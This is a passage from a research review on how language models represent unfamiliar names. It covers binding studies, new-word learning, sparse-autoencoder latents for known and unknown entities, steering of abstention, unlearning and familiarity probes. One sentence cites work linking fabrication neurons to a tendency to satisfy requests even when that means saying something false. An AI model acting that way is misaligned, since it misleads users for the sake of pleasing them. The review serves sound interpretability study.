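The network trained on 200 sequences did not generalize beyond them. The other low-variety networks are more informative because many solved ordinary test sequences without an abstract code. When Li and Webb reversed the roles that tokens had in training, networks with a small vocabulary failed if every token had always played the same role, while networks with a large vocabulary still succeeded. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on familiar material but differ greatly on new combinations. Language models train on varied text, so they should be closer to the networks that learned symbols.

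In the binding task, Li and Webb tested the swapped IDs on entities they call "novel tokens". These were new only in the sense that Li and Webb used the other half of the entities to estimate the ID vectors. Li and Webb do not say that they kept the novel tokens out of the network's training. The result shows that one ID works for many different entities, which supports the symbol hypothesis, but it doesn't show how the network handles an entity it wasn't trained on.

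Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, used a stricter test. They replaced a word's input vector with random numbers, so that the model had no stored information about the word. They first tested BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. In a sentence of the form "The X is Y", the grammar alone shows that X is a noun and Y an adjective. Early in training, a probe could read this from the activations even for random vectors, but by the end of training its accuracy on them had fallen to chance. They found a similar decline in Pythia 1.4B. As training continued, the models came to rely more on stored information about each word and less on its place in the sentence.

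In small networks, periodically resetting the vectors of all tokens early in training can prevent this loss. The resulting networks relied on sentence structure for unseen tokens and on stored knowledge for common ones, so one model can handle words in both ways.

A name like Tovashky is an easier case than a random vector. The name is new, but the model has seen "T", "ov", "ash" and "ky" in many other words, so their vectors are well trained. The decline in BERT is a reason to doubt that models handle arbitrary input as a symbol, but it gives little evidence about how they handle new combinations of known fragments.

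### Images and the shift away from position

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on images also changes how models bind. They trained a small network on texts with up to eight shapes to find which item goes with a given shape, such as the red one. It learned this perfectly but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer lists. Further training on pictures of the shapes, then on a mixture of pictures and text, raised accuracy on longer lists to 69.5%, although the network still never saw more than eight shapes at once during training.

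The patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the text-only network relied almost entirely on order of mention, which fails when a list is longer than any in training. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so the network trained on pictures had to match shapes by their content, and it continued to do so when it returned to text. Part of the gain came from practice with a wider range of positions, since inserting meaningless tokens into the text raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5% without any pictures.

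Large models changed in the same direction. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of text-only Qwen models with the versions that also take images. The ratio of content matching to positional retrieval was higher in the image version in every generation, most clearly in Qwen 3, where it was 2.46 compared with 1.82 in the text-only model.

Buzeta and colleagues call content matching "symbolic", but Li and Webb use that word for codes that ignore a token's content. Content matching corresponds to the lexical retrieval described earlier. None of the tests used invented names. If models increasingly find answers by matching content, a clear and distinctive vector for "Tovashky" may matter more than it did for models that relied mostly on position, but this is untested.

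### Learning a new word from a few uses

An invented name usually comes with some description, which a model must use to work out what kind of thing the name refers to. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models to do this with ordinary words. They took several sentences that use the same word, such as "Susie learned to ski last winter", and replaced the word with a placeholder token. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The same placeholder stood for a different word in each group of sentences, so the model had to infer its meaning each time instead of memorising it.

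The researchers then tested the models on held-out words. A model saw four example sentences for each of four new words and had to decide which of those words another sentence used. Small networks trained from scratch on about as much text as a child hears in a year scored 72% and 77% on two collections of text, where guessing would score 25%. Llama 3 8B, which had far more training, scored 71% and 78% when the invented word "dax" stood in for the missing word.

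Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, changing only the vectors of the placeholder and of a token that separates the sentences. This raised the model's score from 78% to 87% on one collection and from 71% to 79% on the other. In a harder test, the model was given one sentence for each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to choose which word fitted an unrelated sentence. Its score rose from 64% to 83%, where guessing would score 50%. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, the model could already learn a word from context, and a better symbol for "new word" was enough to improve its scores.

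This is good evidence for the symbol hypothesis, with some reservations. "Dax" may have skewed the original model's results by suggesting a meaning. Llama's training data may also have included the hidden words, and even the test sentences, although the small networks' training data did not. Each group of sentences contained only one new word, whereas a prompt that names both Tovashky and her coach would need more than one placeholder.

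Real new words avoid some of these problems. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words, dated their first known use, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 proprietary models. The last task was to identify how a word was formed, for example as a compound or an abbreviation.

| Task | Information given | Older words | Words newer than the training data |
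|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word | Word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word | Word and one sentence using it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the word that fits a sentence | Sentence and four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Identify how the word was formed | Word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Identify how the word was formed | Word and its definition | 57.2% | 59.3% |

A sentence of context helped with newer words about as much as with older ones, but models remained much better at defining the older ones, partly because they already knew some of them. Even among words that a model could not define without context, one sentence led to a correct definition for 39.8% of the older words and 25.8% of the newer ones. The models may have known too little about these older words to define them, but enough to help them understand the sentence.

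In the word-formation task, by contrast, a definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for the new words but only 3.3 for the old ones, leaving accuracy slightly higher for the new words. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. A model has no existing analysis of an unfamiliar name, which can make it easier to use the information in the prompt.

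Experiments with invented languages show that this kind of learning can be uneven. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, short texts in which most invented nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the rest were irregular. When five of nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" for 76% of new nouns and GPT-4o for 42%, compared with 65% for human adults. In a second experiment, neither model learned which small marker words went with which nouns, a kind of binding problem.

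### Longer names as another explanation

Invented names often split into more tokens than famous ones, so a fall in accuracy could reflect length instead of unfamiliarity. MemoReason's robustness checks cover random variation in the models' output and name frequency, but do not equalise the number of tokens. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency matters more than its length, which points towards unfamiliarity, but rare names also tend to be longer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

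*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of unfamiliarity from that of token length. It tested how well models match names written in the Latin alphabet with the same names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Names in Devanagari split into about three times as many tokens. Automatic conversion to Latin letters shortened the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 in a Qwen model, but did not reliably improve the model's performance. Using the established Latin spelling restored performance almost exactly. The automatic conversions matched that spelling for fewer than 5% of the names, so most were shorter but still unfamiliar. Length alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the weaker performance on Devanagari names, at least for real names with a well-known Latin spelling.

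The symbol hypothesis explains most of what models do with new names. The best model in MemoReason still answered 92% of the questions correctly when every name, date and number was replaced, and accuracy fell by less than four points in the names-only test. But familiarity seems to help, especially when a question requires an inference as well as a lookup. It can also reduce accuracy when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

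The existing comparisons cannot show how much of the advantage comes from binding itself. A cleaner test would assign an arbitrary property, such as a locker number, to a famous player and an invented one whose names have the same number of tokens. The model could not have learned either number in training, so any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from how well it represents the name, attaches the number to it and retrieves that number.

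## How models tell a known name from an unknown one

A model can link a home city to "Mirel Tovashky" much as it links one to "Serena Williams", but it can recall facts from training only about Williams. Ferrando and colleagues found that the activations at a name's last token reflect this difference. Some sparse autoencoder latents are active mainly on names the model can recall facts about, and others mainly on names it can't. Much of the later work on recognition starts from these latents, and some of it casts doubt on how much the model relies on them.

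### Sorting names by what the model can recall

To study recognition, researchers first need a set of names that a model knows and a set that it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the completions with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if it gave none. In this study, then, a model recognises names if its activations distinguish those it can recall facts about from those it can't.

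This labelling has two weaknesses besides the lucky guesses and badly chosen questions that the researchers acknowledge. First, it drops every name with exactly one correct attribute, so the two groups differ more than names in everyday prompts would. Second, the unknown names belong to real people and things, many of which may have appeared in the training data. An "unknown" label means the model failed to recall the facts, which is weak evidence that the name was new to it.

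### The separation score

The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at each name's last token and recorded which latents were active. To find latents for unknown names, they calculated a *separation score*:

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f(unknown) is the share of unknown names on which the latent is active, and f(known) is the same share for known names. For known-name latents, the order of subtraction is reversed. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means no separation. The score does not measure how strongly a latent is active.

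A latent might pick out unknown players but miss unknown cities. The researchers therefore calculated a score for each type of entity and ranked latents by their lowest one. Suppose we test two latents on 100 unknown and 100 known names of each type, with these invented counts:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A: active on unknown / known names | 95 / 5 | 90 / 10 | 30 / 10 | 85 / 15 | |
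| Latent A: score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Latent B: active on unknown / known names | 70 / 10 | 65 / 10 | 60 / 15 | 75 / 20 | |
| Latent B: score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Latent A has a higher average than latent B (0.65 compared with 0.54), but latent B ranks first because it works for all four types. The researchers also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, since these respond to many things besides names.

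### What the latents respond to

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked best across all four types were also in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The peak comes somewhat after models finish combining a name's fragments, which makes sense if a model must assemble a name before it can recognise it.

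Small changes to famous names changed which latent was active. The known-name latent was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name latent was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both words in "Turquoise Submarine" are ordinary, so the latent must respond to the combination. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the unknown-name latent, whereas the Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B stayed the top neuron for most misspellings of Obama's name. These results come from different models, but a single model could quite possibly retrieve facts about the intended person and still detect that the name is slightly wrong.

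The 283 songs released after training provide a test on names chosen without regard to the model's errors. The table gives the share of titles on which each latent was active.

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known names | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the latents would be a poor detector on their own. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Some of the known-name activity may be due to overlap between the titles and older text.

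A simpler explanation is that the latents track how predictable the text is. For example, a model expects "Submarine" more after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise". The researchers tested this by comparing the latents' activations on ordinary web text with the probability the model had predicted for each token. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the explanation than they seem, because a latent that is inactive on more than 97% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything measured across a whole text. The researchers also found that tokens which activate the unknown-name latents tend to be less predictable than average. Predictability is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it.

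### Steering towards "unknown" and "known"

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the latents affect how often the model declines to answer. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and searched the answers for standard phrases about lacking information. The model declined some of the questions without intervention, and almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name direction at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the user's message. With this direction added, it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength.

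The strength matters because the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream it was added to. Stronger steering does not always make the model more cautious, as one example shows. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model invented an answer, Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer or reported finding no information about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and from 800 it wrote about a "Leo Barnhart".

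They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, a method called *weight orthogonalization*. If d is a row vector of length 1, every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − W dᵀ d

This subtracts from each row the part that points along d. For example, if d = (1, 0), the row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After this change, no part of the model could write in that direction, and the model abstained much less often. Removal is better evidence than steering in one respect, because it doesn't push the activations to extreme values. But it affects every token and layer, so it can't show that the signal at the name itself is responsible.

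The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown-name direction increased abstention and removing it from the weights reduced abstention, but adding the known-name direction did not make the model abstain less.

### Effects on the recall of facts

Before a model can state a fact about a famous player, later attention heads must move that fact from the player's name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, that do this for all four types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first head promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the second promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

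Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at the name's last token reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it for unknown names. The researchers compared these changes with those from ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The known-name latent increased average attention significantly more than all 10 random latents in both Gemma models and 7 of 10 in Llama. The unknown-name latent reduced it significantly more than 9 of 10 in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so for only 1 of 10, while the second-best unknown-name latent did so for 9.

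This suggests that the unknown-name signal makes the model more likely to abstain and also weakens the process that retrieves an answer. It could also explain how adding the known-name direction leads to fabrication. The heads would then attend strongly to a name that has no facts attached and output whatever they extract from it.

### Why it matters that the base model has these latents

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the *base* model, which has only learned to predict text. The abstention tests used the *chat* model, which developers train further to answer users. Gemma's developers report that this further training included examples that encourage the model to decline rather than make things up. Predicting text rarely requires declining to answer, but recognising a name helps with it, because an article about a famous player usually continues with facts about that player.

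Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training makes new use of a signal the model already had for whether it knows a name. If they are right, developers need to connect that signal to the model's answers rather than teach it which names it knows. They could perhaps do this by having the model decline by default unless a name is familiar. Their explanation would also mean that a chat model could fabricate an answer even though its activations marked the name as unknown.

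Steering alone does not prove that chat training used a direction from the base model. The base and chat models share most of their structure, so a large enough push along that direction might change the chat model's answers even if chat training never used it.

### Whether the latents matter at their usual strength

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this possibility with the two main latents from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent in layer 13 and the unknown-name latent in layer 15. On 800 test names, the known-name latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745.

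Steering also worked, though less completely than before. Over 400 questions, it raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Che and Li used a language model to classify the responses, and a response that gave a substantive answer did not count as abstention even if it also expressed doubt. Matching standard phrases, as in the original study, would have put abstention at 92% for the same steered responses.

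They then set the unknown-name latent to chosen values at the name's last token, and it clearly changed behaviour only at a value several times higher than any the model produced on its own. Without intervention, the latent never exceeded 31.7 on 400 new questions. Setting it to about 15.5, which is high but normal, changed abstention only from 37% to 38.5%, within the margin of error. Setting it to 117.8, the value the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49%.

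The known-name latent failed a similar test. Some entities have a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The residual stream at the common name therefore contains information that helps the model, but this latent does not carry it.

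In their main comparison, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped values between them. They also tested a broader direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. The second column of the table shows what share of the normal difference in abstention appeared when they copied the "unknown" value into the question about a known name. The third shows what share disappeared when they copied the "known" value into the question about an unknown name.

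| What they exchanged | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for the single latents was statistically distinguishable from zero. The broader directions had larger effects. In Llama, adding the "unknown" value to a known name was almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it from an unknown name had little effect, possibly because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. In Gemma, by contrast, removing the value had a larger effect than adding it.

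These tests changed only one token in one layer, so they may underestimate the latents' role. Removing a different direction, which controls whether Gemma follows an instruction to refuse, lowered refusals by 6 points when done at one token and by 45 points when done at every token and layer. This difference could also help explain why weight orthogonalization had such a large effect. Most plausibly, familiarity does influence abstention but is spread over more of the activations than one latent captures.

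Vicentino reached a compatible result in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, using a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.887, but the difference between the two scores was not statistically significant. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used a different method to find sparse directions for fabrication about unknown entities, and could also steer models with them. The original latents and method therefore don't seem to be the only way to detect whether an entity is known.

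### Looking for recognition in single neurons

A sparse autoencoder shows that a signal exists but not how the model computes it. *Localising recognition* traces a simple version of such a signal in GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model. It starts with five known word pairs, such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", and five invented ones, such as "Shark car" and "Bottle Loop". One neuron in the first layer, number 2946, separated the two groups.

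The proposed mechanism needs only two words. One attention head in the first layer compares the current word with the words just before it. In a known pair, the head attends almost entirely to the previous word, while in an unknown pair it spreads its attention over about five words. First words of known pairs, such as "George", raise the neuron's activation and filler words lower it, so the neuron activates only when the head's attention is focused.

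If this explanation is right, it should be possible to work out from the weights which pairs of tokens the model recognises. An earlier post on the same project, *Enumerating objects a model "knows" using entity-detection features*, used the weights to filter all 2.5 billion possible pairs. The attention head alone narrowed them to about a million, and the neuron narrowed them further. The final list included "Harry Potter", "Tony Blair" and "Hong Kong", but also "Marshall Kong" and "Serge Johnson". The post's author roughly estimated that at least half the pairs were real.

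Many of the errors were names that combined an ordinary first name with a famous person's surname. An invented person could easily have such a name, and the neuron would then respond as it does to a familiar one. The response to "Wilson Brown" in Gemma suggests that later layers might correct the mistake, but the post did not test this. The neuron also responded to phrases such as "real estate", so it detects familiar word pairs in general, not just familiar entities.

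*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar detectors in Gemma 2 2B, using questions about places and things such as the invented country Norlandia. One neuron in layer 15 distinguished invented from real entities with 88% accuracy, and one latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. However, the length of the input vector, before any layer had processed it, already gave 83% accuracy. Many of the invented names contained unusual fragments, which makes them easier to detect than "Wilson Brown".

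The researchers could detect the difference between known and unknown names, but their attempts to control it failed. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups did not change the model's behaviour, and amplifying the latent up to 50 times did not make the model abstain more often. The neurons and the latent may only reflect a signal that is also present elsewhere in the model.

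Other studies looked for neurons that predict fabrication. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict it, and links them to a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means saying something false. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that small sets of neurons predict fabrication and that suppressing them affects accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the selection method picks a few neurons from larger groups of correlated ones, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets. These neurons concern wrong answers in general, which can also occur with familiar names. Even so, the selection results are a good reason to be cautious about claims that recognition is located in any particular neuron.

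### Making a known person look unknown

Researchers have also used the recognition latents for *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, for example after a request to delete personal data. Many methods train the model not to produce certain answers, which may leave the facts in place and can damage the model's other abilities. In principle, the best guide would be a second model trained without the unwanted data, but training one is usually too expensive.

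Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used invented people as a substitute. They changed the model's weights until its activations for a real person, such as Stephen King, resembled those for somebody it had never heard of. The training minimised this quantity, one randomly chosen layer at a time:

L = Σ max(z + c, 0) over known-name latents + Σ max(−z + c, 0) over unknown-name latents

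Here z is a latent's value before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, and c is a margin, which they set to 1. Suppose there is one latent of each kind, and King's name gives the known-name latent a value of 3 and the unknown-name latent a value of −2. The loss is then (3 + 1) + (2 + 1) = 7. It reaches zero once the known-name latent is at −1 or lower and the unknown-name latent is at 1 or higher. Training then has nothing left to change, whereas methods that only make certain answers less likely have no such stopping point.

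The researchers tested the method on 100 real people. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy on questions about the target person from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best competing method lowered it to 56.9%. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, compared with 71.6% for the best competing method. Accuracy on questions about other people fell by less than two points in both models.

In a second test, Yamashita and colleagues trained Llama further, until it answered almost no questions about the target person. They then decoded the activations at the last token of the person's name into words and measured what share of the words related to that person. Their method greatly reduced this share in the middle and later layers, while a standard method that trains only on the output left it almost unchanged. The standard method also weakened the known-name latents somewhat but did not activate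 the unknown-name ones. Their own method changed these latents, which is unsurprising because they trained it to do so. The drop in related words is better evidence because the training did not target it directly.

In the main test, however, the models still answered about half of the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy fell to 37.9% on ordinary questions but was 56.3% when the prompts tried to trick it into revealing the facts, so much of the knowledge was still in the model. Making a name look unfamiliar in response to a privacy request does not delete what the model learned about the person.

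### Is this self-knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues wrote in one version of their paper that the latents suggest models "might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that this "shows that models can have self-knowledge". They also note that this ability may be specific to recalling facts and need not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge.

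The term has some support. The labels came from the model's own successes and failures, so the latents predict something about this particular model. One latent also works for players, films, cities and songs, so it probably encodes more than facts about basketball.

But the same pattern would appear if the latents measured how well a name matches names in the training data. Models can usually recall more facts about names that appear often in that data. To separate exposure from recall, researchers would need names that appear often but with few facts, and rare names whose facts the model learned anyway. If the latents followed recall in those cases, "self-knowledge" would be a better description. The plumber called Michael Jordan is a similar case, because his name should match one in the training data although the model has learned nothing about him.

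The model's direct reports of what it knows are also unreliable. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the latents shifted these answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. This is a reason to hesitate before crediting the model with much knowledge of its own ignorance, even if it can sort known names from unknown ones.

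The researchers found another latent, in the earlier model Gemma 2B, that comes closer to representing doubt about an answer. They measured it just before the answer begins and excluded questions on which the model abstained. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. But on ordinary web text, the same latent is active on statements that the cause of a fire is under investigation or that a patient's condition was not disclosed. It seems to represent missing information in general, regardless of who lacks it. A model could use such a concept to predict its own errors without having a separate representation of itself.

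"Name recognition" is therefore a more accurate term for what the main latents have been shown to do. It also allows for cases where a model recognises a name but is wrong about the person.

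## Unfamiliar, nonexistent and unreliable are different things

Suppose a detector reads a model's activations after the question "Who is Mirel Tovashky?" and returns a high "unknown" score. A user could take the score to mean that the name was rare in the training text, that no such person exists, or that the model's answer will be wrong. These often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. But they predict different results when researchers compare famous people, obscure real people and invented ones:

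| If a high score means that | Famous and obscure names | Obscure and invented names | Right and wrong answers about famous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name was rare in training | differ | score nearly alike | score alike |
| the person does not exist | score alike | differ | score alike |
| the answer will be wrong | differ | score nearly alike | differ |

### Famous, obscure and invented names

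Brzezinka made these comparisons in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model was asked about 504 names, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). A typical prompt, translated from Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Activations at the name's own last token separated the groups slightly better, but an odd spelling could affect them directly.

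Besides linear probes, Brzezinka used a simpler measure of how widely activity spreads over a layer's MLP neurons. The idea was that recalling stored knowledge might involve a few neurons strongly, while making something up might involve many weakly. Each neuron's share of the activity is

p(i) = a(i)² / Σ a(j)²

where a(i) is the neuron's activation. The *inverse participation ratio* is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p(i)². If four neurons share the activity equally, it is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, and if one neuron has all of it, it is 1. A second version uses the entropy of the shares, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is low when activity is concentrated.

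The table gives the AUROC for athletes. "Spread" is whichever of the two measures did better, at its best layer.

| Model | Famous vs invented, probe | Famous vs invented, spread | Famous vs obscure, spread | Obscure vs invented, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

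On this signal, obscure athletes differed from famous ones at least about as clearly as invented athletes did. If the signal registered nonexistence, the obscure athletes should have looked like the famous ones, because both are real. Probes also scored higher at separating famous from obscure names (0.998 or more) than obscure from invented ones (0.82 to 0.91).

The values in the last column are still above 0.5, so the models do not treat obscure and invented names identically. Part of the excess over 0.5 comes from choosing the best of many layers. When Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels for famous and invented names, the best layer reached about 0.70 in one shuffle out of twenty. The smallest model's 0.699 could be luck, but the larger models' results probably are not. Those results may reflect spelling, or some familiarity with the parts of real names.

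Galeone and colleagues found a similar pattern in English with Gemma 2 2B. The output of one attention head perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, and it separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

### Name length and the wording of the question

The invented athletes' names were slightly longer, but this can't explain the main result. Among writers and musicians, token count did not separate invented from famous names (AUROC 0.50 to 0.51), while the spread measures still scored 0.95 to 0.98. With the two larger models' tokenizer, token count also barely separated famous from obscure athletes (0.52), while the spread measures separated them almost perfectly.

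The choice of layer matters little too. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the spread measures still scored 0.93 to 0.97 and the probes 0.98 to 0.99. The spread measures do depend on the cut-off for extreme activations. The published cut-off was the best of four that Brzezinka tried on the smallest model, and the other three gave 0.89 to 0.91.

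The wording of the question had a larger effect. Probes trained on one category usually worked on the others, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the model. But in the 7B model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. Prompts about cities began with "What is", while prompts about people began with "Who is". Brzezinka therefore repeated the test for cities and writers, using "What do you know about" for both. Probes trained on writers then separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models. Probes trained on cities still scored between 0.82 and 0.98 on writers, with the lowest score in the largest model. Wording therefore explains the failure from writers to cities, but the cause of the failure from cities to writers is unknown.

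Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, later asked the questions in English while leaving the Polish names unchanged. Probes trained on the Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for distinguishing famous from invented names. On names absent from their training data, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik, but only 74% to 93% in two of Google's multilingual Gemma 4 models. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports a related signal that separates known from unknown questions. It was in the middle to upper-middle layers in every language tested, and a simple linear correction could transfer it from one language to another.

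### Ten bands of popularity

Famous and invented names are too easy to tell apart for a comparison between them to show whether familiarity is a matter of degree. For the later study, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real names in the same four categories and added 240 invented ones. The real names fell into ten equal bands based on visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages over 12 months, from almost none to very many. Token count did not separate the real names from the invented ones.

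Brzezinka trained a probe on each of twelve models to distinguish the three most popular bands from the invented names, then tested whether the probe's scores also ranked all the real names by popularity. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and pageviews, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Family | Training on Polish | Sizes tested | Correlation |
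|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | specialised in Polish | 1.5B to 11B | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | continued training on Polish text | 4B to 12B | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | multilingual | E4B and 12B | 0.09 in both |
| Qwen3 | multilingual | 1.7B to 14B | −0.01 to 0.11 |

In Bielik, the correlation rose with model size, from 0.35 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. Size did little to raise it in Qwen3, where the 14B model scored lower than every Polish-adapted model in the table, including the 1.5B Bielik.

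These families differ in many ways besides their training text, and four families are a small sample. The best evidence comes from the PLLuM models, which are existing models trained further on Polish. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its descendant PLLuM 12B, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its descendant. The size, architecture and tokenizer stayed the same in each pair, so the added training must account for the increase. Most of the increase presumably comes from the Polish text, though the PLLuM models were also trained to follow instructions.

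Gemma 4's results in the earlier study had already suggested the same thing. On the original 504 names, the spread measures scored 0.92 or more for cities and writers, but only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland. Brzezinka had labelled these people as famous, but Gemma produced few correct facts about them. The signal was weakest for the names the model was least likely to have learned, which is consistent with the signal depending on exposure.

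Even the best correlation, 0.57, leaves much of the order unexplained. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the probe was trained on popular names and so partly learned to detect popularity. That would not explain the differences between model families, because every model's probe had the same kind of training.

### Counting names in the training text

Pageviews measure the interest of human readers, so they are only a proxy for how often a name appeared in a model's training data. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared pageviews with how often 2,000 entities occurred in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, whose training data is public. The average correlation was 0.76, but it was only 0.10 among the rarest entities.

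Correlations are usually lower within a narrow range, but at 0.10, pageviews are almost useless for telling which of two rare names occurred more often. Brzezinka's lowest bands are therefore probably poorly ordered, which would weaken the correlations in the table. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model to compare entities in pairs, its popularity ranking matched the counts better than pageviews did, with correlations of 0.80 overall and 0.31 among rare entities.

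*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) supports using pageviews as a rough guide for models whose training text is secret. It compared pageviews with the average log-probability a model assigns to a name's tokens. Across 22 models, the correlation averaged 0.70 and was never below 0.51.

A correlation with popularity doesn't show whether training a model on text about an entity changes the signal. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this directly. They first trained a probe on the activations at a name's last token to estimate what share of questions about the entity a model would answer correctly. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time. Accuracy on questions about the entity rose by an average of 0.16, and the original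 probe's score rose by 0.18. This is stronger evidence that exposure changes the signal than any comparison between famous and obscure names, because the entity and its spelling stay the same.

### Existence and exposure

One of Brzezinka's results seems to support the view that the probes detect nonexistence rather than rarity. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the scores hardly changed from the least to the most popular band of real names, but they still separated real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the larger Gemma model and 0.86 for the largest Qwen model. If the probes detected only rarity, the least popular real names should have scored much closer to the invented ones.

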